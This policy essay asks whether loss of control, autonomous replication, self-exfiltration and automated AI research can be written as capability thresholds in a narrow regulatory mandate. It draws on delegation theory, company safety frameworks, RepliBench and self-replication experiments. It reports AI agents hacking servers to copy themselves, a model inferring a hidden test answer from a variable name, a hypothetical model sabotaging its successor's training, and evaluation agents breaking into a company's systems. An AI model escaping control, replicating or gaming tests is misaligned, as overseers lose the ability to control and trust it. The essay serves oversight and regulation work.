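# Loss of control and automated AI research as hazards in narrowly written AI mandates

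## Narrow mandates and the hazards that are hard to list

An enumerated mandate lets a regulator act only on hazards named in a list. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence take this form. Under such a mandate, a public body could order a company to hold back an AI model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, but not because it might put illustrators out of work. The attraction is democratic, since a short list lets elected legislators decide which hazards a regulator's unelected staff may act on. But some of the hazards that most worry AI safety researchers involve AI systems that slip out of human control or that speed up the making of better AI systems, and it is not obvious how to list either hazard in words that a regulator could apply and a court could check.

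A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training sets the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds to input. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model, so many developers guard them closely, though some publish theirs. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a cloud-computing account, that works on a task over many steps with little supervision. Given a payment card, for example, an agent can rent a server rather than just describe how to do it, as a chatbot would.

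### Why an unelected regulator needs a stated goal

The political scientist Majone (1998) argued in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that legislators now delegate decisions to regulators mainly to gain credibility. The need for expertise alone does not explain delegation, because politicians could take experts' advice and keep the decision themselves. Majone pointed to tax law, where elected politicians manage to design very detailed rules. Credibility is harder for them because a government cannot bind its successor. A water company that has sunk its money into pipes has reason to fear that a later minister will force prices below cost, and that fear will lead it to invest too little. An independent regulator makes the promise of fair treatment believable.

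Majone wrote that elected politicians can delegate their powers to a regulator but not their legitimacy, so the regulator has to earn its own. It does so partly through procedure, above all by giving reasons that courts and the public can examine, and partly through results. A narrow mandate matters for results because outsiders can hold an agency to them only if it has a specific objective and a limited field. Majone also saw that an agency's decisions have effects outside its field. A pollution rule, for example, may lead to job losses. Where such effects are large, he thought elected politicians should settle the conflict of values openly. In Germany, the economics minister could overrule the Cartel Office on a merger, but first had to obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission, and so seldom did.

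Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, set out to explain delegation rather than to say when it is right, and their account gives the narrow mandate less support. They wrote that politicians delegate to make promises credible, gain expertise, make rules more efficiently and escape blame for unpopular policies. An agency's "zone of discretion" is the powers that politicians grant it, minus the controls they keep for shaping or reversing its decisions. Legislators who want a smaller zone can therefore grant fewer powers, as an enumerated mandate does, or grant more and keep stronger controls. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expected strong later controls where a field is uncertain and politicians hope to improve the terms of policy as problems emerge, which is a fair description of AI. They also reported that agencies outgrow their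 founders' intentions. British governments expected their competition authorities to be largely symbolic, a gesture to reassure business, but the authorities came to wield considerable power.

The most demanding criteria come from a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, argued that too much government power lies in unelected hands and that technocracy should retreat a bit. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on an economics blog, reprints the conditions under which he would let a legislature give power to an agency shielded from day-to-day politics. There must first be a wide public debate, and then all of these must hold:

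1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Politicians have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about the distribution of political power.
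6. The legislature has the capacity to oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can bestow enough esteem on officials to help bind them to the goal.

Tucker added that outsiders must be able to monitor the objective and that legislators must understand it. An agency, in his view, exists to commit the state to a purpose, and in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) thought that a vague commitment hardly counts as one. A central bank told to hold inflation at a stated percentage can visibly fail, whereas one told to maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term can nearly always claim to be on course.

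Vague goals also let politicians change policy by changing personnel. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help firms raise capital. Tucker noted in 2018 that its new chair planned to shift the emphasis to raising capital. Politicians could do the same with a regulator instructed to make AI "safe and beneficial".

American constitutional law is much less strict. The US Supreme Court set the test in 1928, in *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, a dispute over the import duty on barium dioxide. Congress had told the president to adjust duties by up to 50 percent to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and Calvin Coolidge had raised this one from four cents a pound to six. The taxpayers objected that Congress had given away its power. The Court held that Congress may delegate if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for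 the delegate to follow. The justices conceded that officials might find it hard to calculate the cost difference exactly, but they considered it enough that Congress had made clear which difference it meant.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court restated the test. Congress must make the general policy and the limits of the agency's power clear enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. It must give more guidance when an agency can affect the entire economy than when the agency settles a narrow technical point. The Court added that it has almost always found the guidance sufficient. The law at issue even lets the Federal Communications Commission redefine "universal service" as technology advances, provided that it considers whether a service is essential, affordable and widely used. A mandate to prevent "loss of control of AI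 systems" might well satisfy the Court and still fail Tucker's conditions, so the case for listing hazards that officials can measure rests far more on political theory than on American law.

Tucker's theory now applies less well to the United States. He wrote his conditions for agencies insulated from both elected branches, and he thought executive agencies had some democratic legitimacy because the president has daily leverage over them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court did not extend the same freedom to the Federal Reserve, according to the headline of the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court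 allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new American AI regulator would probably answer to the president more directly than Tucker's agencies do, which weakens the argument that nobody elected is in charge of it but also makes a loosely worded mandate easier for a president to bend.

### From a stated goal to a short list

A body charged with protecting the public from the harms of AI would fail Tucker's conditions. Nobody could say when it had succeeded, and it would have to decide how many jobs to trade for how much growth, or how much false speech to tolerate. Tucker reserves such choices about values and distribution for elected politicians. A mandate that excluded them would cover only a short list of disasters that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down hospitals and the power grid. A regulator needs a sign that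 a model is dangerous before such a disaster happens. The natural candidate is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers a duty or a safeguard when an AI model reaches it.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a proposal of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the US government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training), from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would address four catastrophic risks: biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic justifies the narrow scope by the need to prevent government overreach and protect innovation, not by delegation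 theory. Although a company that the law would bind has its own reasons to want the law narrow, the last two risks on Anthropic's list are not weapons.

Anthropic also has the fewest remedies for loss of control and automated research. To make society more resilient to biological attack, it recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. For cyber attack, it recommends hardening the software that the internet runs on. It concedes that the agenda for loss of control and automated research is less developed, and offers directions for work, such as the capacity to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control and infrastructure for shutting them down. Tucker wanted good reason to expect that a regulator's instruments would work before the regulator was given them, and that condition looks hard to meet for these two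 hazards.

Lists also go out of date. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy in February 2026, less than two and a half years after the first version. The company removed radiological and nuclear risks, added a category for sabotage by AI systems and redefined its threshold for automated research. A company can make such changes whenever it likes, but American laws, as Tucker observed, are hard to pass and then hard to change. He argued that a statute should say in advance how elected politicians may extend an agency's powers if its mandate proves inadequate in a disaster. This would keep the agency from stretching its powers by itself, but it works only if the politicians have time to act.

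### Four hazards that do not look like weapons

**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user and people cannot readily regain control. This can happen while the system is still on the developer's own machines. Suppose a developer lets a model write and run the code that trains the next model, and the model alters that code so that its successor keeps an aim nobody approved. If the staff do not notice, they have lost control. The sabotage category in Anthropic's policy covers this sort of case, which Williams and Freund describe as the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets manipulates how its successors are trained or deployed.

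**Autonomous replication** is an AI system getting copies of itself running, and keeping them running, without human help. For example, an agent with access to a customer's cloud account might rent a second server, install its own model there and earn money online to pay the next bill. Earning money matters as much as copying, because a copy stops running if nobody pays for its server. If the developer has published the model's weights, the agent does not have to steal them.

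**Self-exfiltration** is an AI system moving its own weights out of the developer's systems without permission. An agent that maintains a company's servers might find a password for the weight storage and send the files to an outside machine. A human spy could take the same files, and some of the same security measures would stop both, but the spy would have to break in, while the agent already works inside with permissions the company gave it. Self-exfiltration can also happen without replication, if nobody ever runs the stolen files.

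**Automated AI research** means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. A developer might have a thousand agents propose changes to its training method, run the experiments and keep whatever works, and get a year's planned improvement in six months. Anthropic treats this as already under way.

Anthropic lists automated AI research as a risk because it could amplify the other three. It brings forward the date at which a model can help make a virus or evade its overseers, and leaves everyone less time to prepare. The research is not harmful in itself, and it also brings the benefits of better models sooner. In the 2026 policy that Williams and Freund describe, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. At that pace, if a regulator took a year to write a safety rule, the field would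 make two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate before the rule was published.

Automated AI research is therefore an awkward entry for anyone who follows Tucker. He wanted a delegated goal to concern a major social cost, but the social cost of automated research is indirect and comes from harms that may already be on the list. Restricting it would also regulate the pace of an industry and affect which companies and countries get ahead, which is close to the kind of choice he reserved for elected politicians. But if automated research is left off the list, a regulator that watches only for weapons might catch a dangerous model only when it has finished building a more dangerous one.

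Can legislators write these four hazards as thresholds that a regulator can measure and a legislature can check? And does a mandate that lists only weapons exclude all four, or do its weapons entries cover some of them?

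## What a measurable threshold needs, shown on weapons

A threshold that a regulator can apply has five parts. A threat model describes who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and how bad it would be. The capability is what an AI model would need to be able to do to make that harm more likely. A test measures the capability, a cut-off marks the result that counts as dangerous, and a consequence follows when a model reaches it. Drink-driving law has the same parts. Drunk drivers kill people, and alcohol in the blood makes them drive badly. A breath test estimates the amount, and most American states set the limit at 0.08 percent. A driver over the limit can lose their licence without the police having to prove that they were about to crash.

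Chemical and biological weapons should be among the easiest AI hazards to handle in this way, so the gaps in their thresholds show how much it is fair to expect from a threshold for replication or automated research. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has one row for known kinds of weapons and another for new ones. The table divides both rows into the five parts.

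| Part | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, uses a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
| Capability | Significantly helping them to make or obtain the weapon and use it | Standing in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
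| Test | None named | None named |
| Cut-off | The word "significantly" | Whether the team could now manage without the specialist, whom it would have needed with only the AI models of 2023 |
| Consequence | Filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, continual attempts to break the filters, and security against theft of the weights | Protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat |

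The policy deliberately names no tests. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024 it stopped fixing tests ahead of time, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them first. The policy therefore specifies the threat model and the capability, and staff choose tests and cut-offs as new models arrive. If a statute divided the work the same way, legislators would name the disaster they were concerned about, and the agency would exercise much of its discretion in deciding how capable a model must be to cross the threshold.

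### An uplift trial and its cut-off

Uplift is how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a limited set of partners in April, reports an experiment to measure uplift. The testers asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make but already in the scientific literature. Each had 16 hours. Six worked with the internet alone, ten with an earlier model called Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The model also made five attempts on its own.

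Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point scale that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the people using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, 10 percent of the total. They averaged 4.3, compared with 4.0 for the model working alone and 6.6 for the group using Opus 4.6. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one, and the best had two critical failures.

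The model helped, but the result was well short of the cut-off. The known-weapons threshold concerns people with undergraduate degrees, and these participants had far more training, which affects how reassuring the result is. If they fail with the model's help, novices presumably would too, but if they had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell what a novice could do. The trial also stopped at the written protocol, and Anthropic emphasises that carrying out even a perfect one would remain difficult for experts.

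The samples are small, and one comparison suggests the results may be noisy. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by a later group using its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference. Either way, a gap of about one critical failure is hard to interpret, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 is only 1.3.

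Also, the cut-off applies only to the quality of the assisted protocols, so a group of sufficiently skilled virologists could pass it with a useless model. A cut-off on uplift would apply to the difference in quality between the assisted group's protocols and the control group's.

Other tests of the same model gave different results. More than a dozen experts probed it for help with weapons development, and their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which met Anthropic's cut-off for known weapons. On two long automated virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, it scored 0.81 and 0.94. Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the known-weapons threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. A company can choose to be cautious with its own product despite such doubts, but a regulator that had to show a court that the model was over the threshold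 would need to explain why the expert ratings and the automated tasks should outweigh the trial.

For novel weapons, most of the evidence suggested that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic would have worried if at least a third of the experts had given the model the top rating, and none did. It also gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophe, and would have considered even one plan notable if graders had judged it both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out. The graders found technical gaps in the best plan. An automated test, which Dyno Therapeutics had already given to 57 human specialists, was less reassuring. It involved predicting how well RNA sequences would work and designing better ones. On both tasks, the model's average score beat at least three quarters of the specialists, which passed Anthropic's first cut-off, but it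 did not pass the second, the best human score. Anthropic treats the test as an early indicator that is not sufficient by itself, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

### Five criteria for a place on the list

Before anyone designs a test, somebody has to decide which capabilities deserve one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the equivalent policy of the company behind ChatGPT, tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

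1. Plausible. OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. This screens out a general dread of clever machines that comes with no account of what they would do.
2. Measurable. Evaluators must be able to build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm. This screens out dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, however real they are.
3. Severe. The harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This screens out most fraud and harassment.
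4. Net new. People could not already have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021. This screens out help that a textbook or a search engine gave already.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it. This screens out slow damage that a society can notice and correct, such as the gradual decline of a trade.

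When OpenAI introduced these criteria in April 2025, it kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on its list. It removed persuasion, which it said did not fit the criteria and mostly needed society-wide remedies. It put nuclear and radiological weapons, along with autonomous replication, on a second list of capabilities for further research. It said it made the nuclear decision partly because working weapons require scarce materials and equipment, and partly because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information.

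Few people would call nuclear weapons an implausible or minor danger. Whether a hazard can be measured depends on the testers' abilities as well as on the hazard itself, so a regulator that could act only on measurable capabilities would be unable to address some serious dangers until testing improved. This is tolerable in a company's policy, but a statute is much harder to amend, so the same criterion there could keep a hazard off the list for years.

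### Why weapons fit the form

With weapons, the threat is a person who uses the model to do harm. A policy can describe that person by education and budget, as Anthropic's does. Testers can recruit people with similar training, give some of them the model and see what they manage to do. The developer also knows where to put its filters, because someone who wants the model's help has to ask for it.

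The harm is also of a known kind. Anthropic's graders could use a list of 18 fatal errors because virologists have carried out the procedure and know where it goes wrong. COVID-19 gives the policy a measure of severity that any legislator understands, but no past event provides a comparable measure for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

Testers also have a comparison group, since people can attempt the same task without the model. Anthropic compares its models with what people could do with the tools of 2023, and OpenAI uses those of 2021. If testers instead compared each model with the previous one, each release might add too little to cross the threshold, even if the total help had become large. But as AI becomes part of ordinary laboratory work, testers will find it harder to recruit people who work as scientists did in 2023, and the control group will look less and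 less like the people a real plot would involve.

### Wording and cut-offs that do not hold still

Despite these advantages, Anthropic did not apply the novel-weapons threshold as written on its first use under the rewritten policy. In April 2026 the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already met it, because they made such people more productive in general. Its testers instead looked for the kind of help a world-leading expert could give, which was closer to the wording of an earlier version of the policy.

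Seven weeks later, on May 26, Anthropic replaced the wording with the version in the table above. The new text defines enough help as replacing a scarce specialist. It also lowers the severity threshold from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. Both changes look like improvements. But if the April wording had been law, a regulator could have read it literally and held back models that Anthropic thought safe, or read it as Anthropic did and faced a lawsuit for departing from the text.

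OpenAI also found it "difficult" to set a cut-off for each of three new tests for its highest level of biological capability, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests all use unpublished laboratory data. The company chose provisional cut-offs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set the cut-off at an R² of 0.60, where 1 means perfect predictions, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI expects to revise the methods and the cut-offs.

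It also retired an older test in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many of the five were correct, but some versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test's software that included "single_true".

Many limits in ordinary regulation rest on expert opinion, so relying on a survey of 14 people does not disqualify a threshold. However, officials cannot check an R² of 0.60 against outcomes the way they can check a blood-alcohol limit against crash records. They have no record of AI-assisted epidemics, which the threshold is meant to prevent.

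### A cyber threshold in use

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each capability it tracks. At the High level the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model, and at the Critical level it needs them even during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets given only a goal. If a model reached this level, the 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, noted that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

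OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it was monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also told the US government that it would delay the release, and did so voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. The company released it two days later, initially limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

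The evidence was strong, but no single score decided the matter. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The framework gives no number for "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether these results were enough.

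The consequence was also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused its largest planned training run but continued smaller-scale training, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. This arguably complied with the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified its safeguards, which it did within weeks. But OpenAI wrote the safeguards, judged them sufficient and stood to gain from the release. A legislature that copied this threshold would have to specify who decides when the halt ends.

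It would also have to choose whether the regulator can act when a developer fails to rule out a danger, or only once the danger is proven. OpenAI took its first precautions when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. A regulator that had to wait for proof would have lost those weeks, during which the developer was using and training the model. Letting the regulator act earlier would avoid that delay, but it would also give the regulator power over models that turned out to be harmless, and there would be more such models the harder a capability is to test.

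Cyber capability is often grouped with weapons, but the attacker can be the AI model itself. OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It had reason to worry about the latter because agents running one of its hacking evaluations had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The same tests of hacking skill are relevant to both dangers, but filtering customers' requests does not stop a model from misbehaving while its developer is training it.

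Anthropic's voluntary policy has no row for cyber risk. The company kept Mythos Preview from general release in April largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and it says the policy did not require this. A regulator limited to the policy's rows would have had no authority over that hazard. Anthropic's proposal for legislation does include cyber risk.

### How far the difference is one of degree

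If disputed tests or changing wording were reason enough to reject a threshold for replication or automated research, they would also be reason enough to reject the weapons thresholds. Those also rely on words like "significantly" and on provisional cut-offs, and developers have had to interpret or rewrite them within months of first applying them. The weapons thresholds are better in these respects only in degree, and the difference may shrink as tests for other hazards improve.

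A deeper difference is that weapons trials assume a human culprit. An uplift trial compares what people can do with the model and without it. When the model itself is the culprit, removing it leaves nobody to cause the harm, so the comparison reveals nothing. Testers then need to know whether the model could do the harmful thing, whether it would, and whether its surroundings would let it. Automated research is closer to weapons on this point, because testers can compare researchers who have AI with researchers who do not. But faster research is not a harm in itself, so graders have no equivalent of the 18 fatal errors for judging how much acceleration is too much.

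## Autonomous replication and self-exfiltration as thresholds

Replication was one of the first hazards not involving human misuse that anyone tried to define as a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, ran the first tests in 2023. It built simple agents from the leading models of the time and gave them a dozen tasks that a self-copying system would have to manage. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Developers and testers still use METR's name for these abilities, "autonomous replication and adaptation".

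### From trigger to research topic

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required ASL-3 for any model that could replicate autonomously. ASL-3 is the stricter package of safeguards that the company now applies against known chemical and biological weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint", which led to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but did not make any safeguard compulsory. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

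The February 2026 rewrite removed replication from Anthropic's list of thresholds. The closest remaining entry is the sabotage category, which covers only models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. An agent copying itself across rented servers might not fall under that category.

OpenAI once treated replication as part of a broader category called "model autonomy". When it split that category up in April 2025, it made replication a research category rather than a tracked one, alongside autonomy over long tasks, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI said it did this because the threat model for replication was not yet mature enough. Some research categories still trigger requirements. For example, a model that can work alone for long periods needs a report on its safeguards against misalignment if it also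 reaches the High level in any tracked category. For replication, the only response listed in OpenAI's framework is to make it a tracked category, and the framework sets no threshold for doing so.

OpenAI's definition also requires that a system be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep growing, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using any capability that OpenAI already tracks. An agent that broke into servers to make room for its copies would therefore probably count as a cybersecurity problem. The definition would still cover an agent that rents its servers and pays for them through fraud or honest work. Excluding tracked capabilities is a sensible way to avoid counting the same danger twice, but it makes the category much narrower than its name suggests.

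Both companies' doubts were mainly about the threat model, the first of a threshold's five parts. Anthropic was no longer convinced that the ability was dangerous enough at the level it had chosen, and OpenAI had not yet settled how the harm would happen. Meanwhile, the tests have improved a good deal.

### Testing the stages one at a time

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, by breaking replication down into the abilities it requires. They fall into four stages:

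1. Obtaining resources. The agent gets money or computing power. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and buying time on a cloud provider's machines.
2. Obtaining weights. The agent gets hold of the files that a copy needs. If the developer keeps those files secret, this stage is self-exfiltration.
3. Replicating onto compute. The agent gets a working copy running on another machine.
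4. Persisting. The agent keeps its access to that machine.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to run copies and keep access to the machines. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

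How capable a model appears on RepliBench depends on which score is reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when measured by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model reaches 50 percent on a task by succeeding in about 6.7 percent of single attempts. If a model had that success rate at each of four stages and only one attempt at each, it would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs.

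### Testing the whole chain

Other researchers have tested the stages together. The best-known early results came from Fudan University in Shanghai, where a team reported in 2025 that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, had copied itself in 70 percent of attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this study and a similar one gave the agent direct access to the destination machine. With access to both machines, the agent only had to carry out an installation, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. Still, an agent that has rented a server also has access to both machines, so the Fudan result covers part of what a self-copying system would have to do.

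Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested replication that also required hacking. Their agent had to break into a web server and leave a working copy of a model running on it, with no human help after the first instruction. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

The Claude and GPT models in the experiment could not copy themselves because their weights are stored on their developers' machines, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model whose files the researchers had made available. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves. The last column of the table counts refusals as failures, whereas the researchers excluded them.

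| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

Excluding refusals more than doubles GPT-5.4's score. This is reasonable when the aim is to measure what a model can do, especially for open-weight models, because people who have the weights can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, refusals are a safeguard, though perhaps an unreliable one. If a statute specified only a "success rate", whoever ran the test could decide whether to count refusals.

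The researchers also checked whether a copy could make further copies. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. Each attempt targeted a server with a different flaw. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and reached others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

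In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether models could copy themselves onto cheap household electronics. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that it reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

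Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his three complaints: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. The complaint about orders has little force against a test of capability, since testers cannot find out whether a model can do something unless it tries. The complaint about passwords is more serious, because it means the eight-machine result is weak evidence of what the programs could do on protected networks.

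### Turning four scores into one

Suppose a model succeeds at the four RepliBench stages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These figures are invented, but they match the AI Security Institute's finding that the early stages are easier than the late ones. The average is 0.75, which makes it sound as if the model can usually replicate.

An agent has to get through every stage, however. If success at one stage does not affect the chances at the next, the probability of completing a single attempt is the product of the four:

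0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3024

The model completes the whole chain in about 30 percent of attempts, which puts its probability of failure at 0.6976. If it makes ten independent attempts that nobody notices, the probability that all ten fail is 0.6976^10, or about 0.027, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent.

Suppose also that a regulator has set the cut-off at 50 percent. Whether this model crosses it depends on the score:

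| Score | Result | Over a 50% cut-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four stages | 75% | Yes |
| Weakest stage | 60% | Yes |
| Whole chain, one attempt | 30% | No |
| Whole chain, at least once in ten attempts | 97% | Yes |
| Three generations of copies, one attempt each | 3% | No |

The model is the same in every row, so legislators who wrote "50 percent" into a statute without naming the score would leave the threshold largely undefined.

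The 30 percent figure assumes that the stages are independent, and testing each stage separately cannot show whether they are. The four scores are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 60 percent for the full chain. If every case that passes the hardest stage also passes the others, the chain succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the model fails different cases at each stage, the failures add up to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 percent, and the chain never succeeds.

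Failures can also occur between stages. In the Palisade experiment, the larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64 percent of runs. It then had to brief a second agent to do the copying, and that agent found the model's files in only about 40 percent of the successful break-ins. About three quarters of the runs that got that far produced a working copy, for an overall success rate of 19 percent. Most of the failures after the break-in happened at the handover. A test of the copying stage alone would probably have missed them, because the testers would have told the agent where the files were.

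The 97 percent figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the model can always copy itself onto 30 percent of machines and never onto the rest. The chance of at least one success would still be about 97 percent if it made ten attempts on ten randomly chosen machines, but only 30 percent if it made all ten on the same randomly chosen machine. Later attempts can also improve on earlier ones. Nolan reports that when small models in the Anthropic study left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones.

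Detection changes the result even more. If each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of alerting someone who stops the whole effort, the probability of at least one success in ten falls from 97 to about 46 percent. If every failure raises the alarm, the probability drops back to 30 percent, because the agent gets only one attempt.

Replication in the wild and self-exfiltration therefore need different scores. An open-weight agent loose on the internet can try thousands of badly protected machines, and most of their owners will never notice a failed attempt, so replication should be scored over many attempts. A model that tries to take its own weights out of its developer's systems has one target, and the people guarding it should be watching, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters more, at least if the monitoring works. A single cut-off for both hazards would be too lenient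 for replication or too strict for self-exfiltration.

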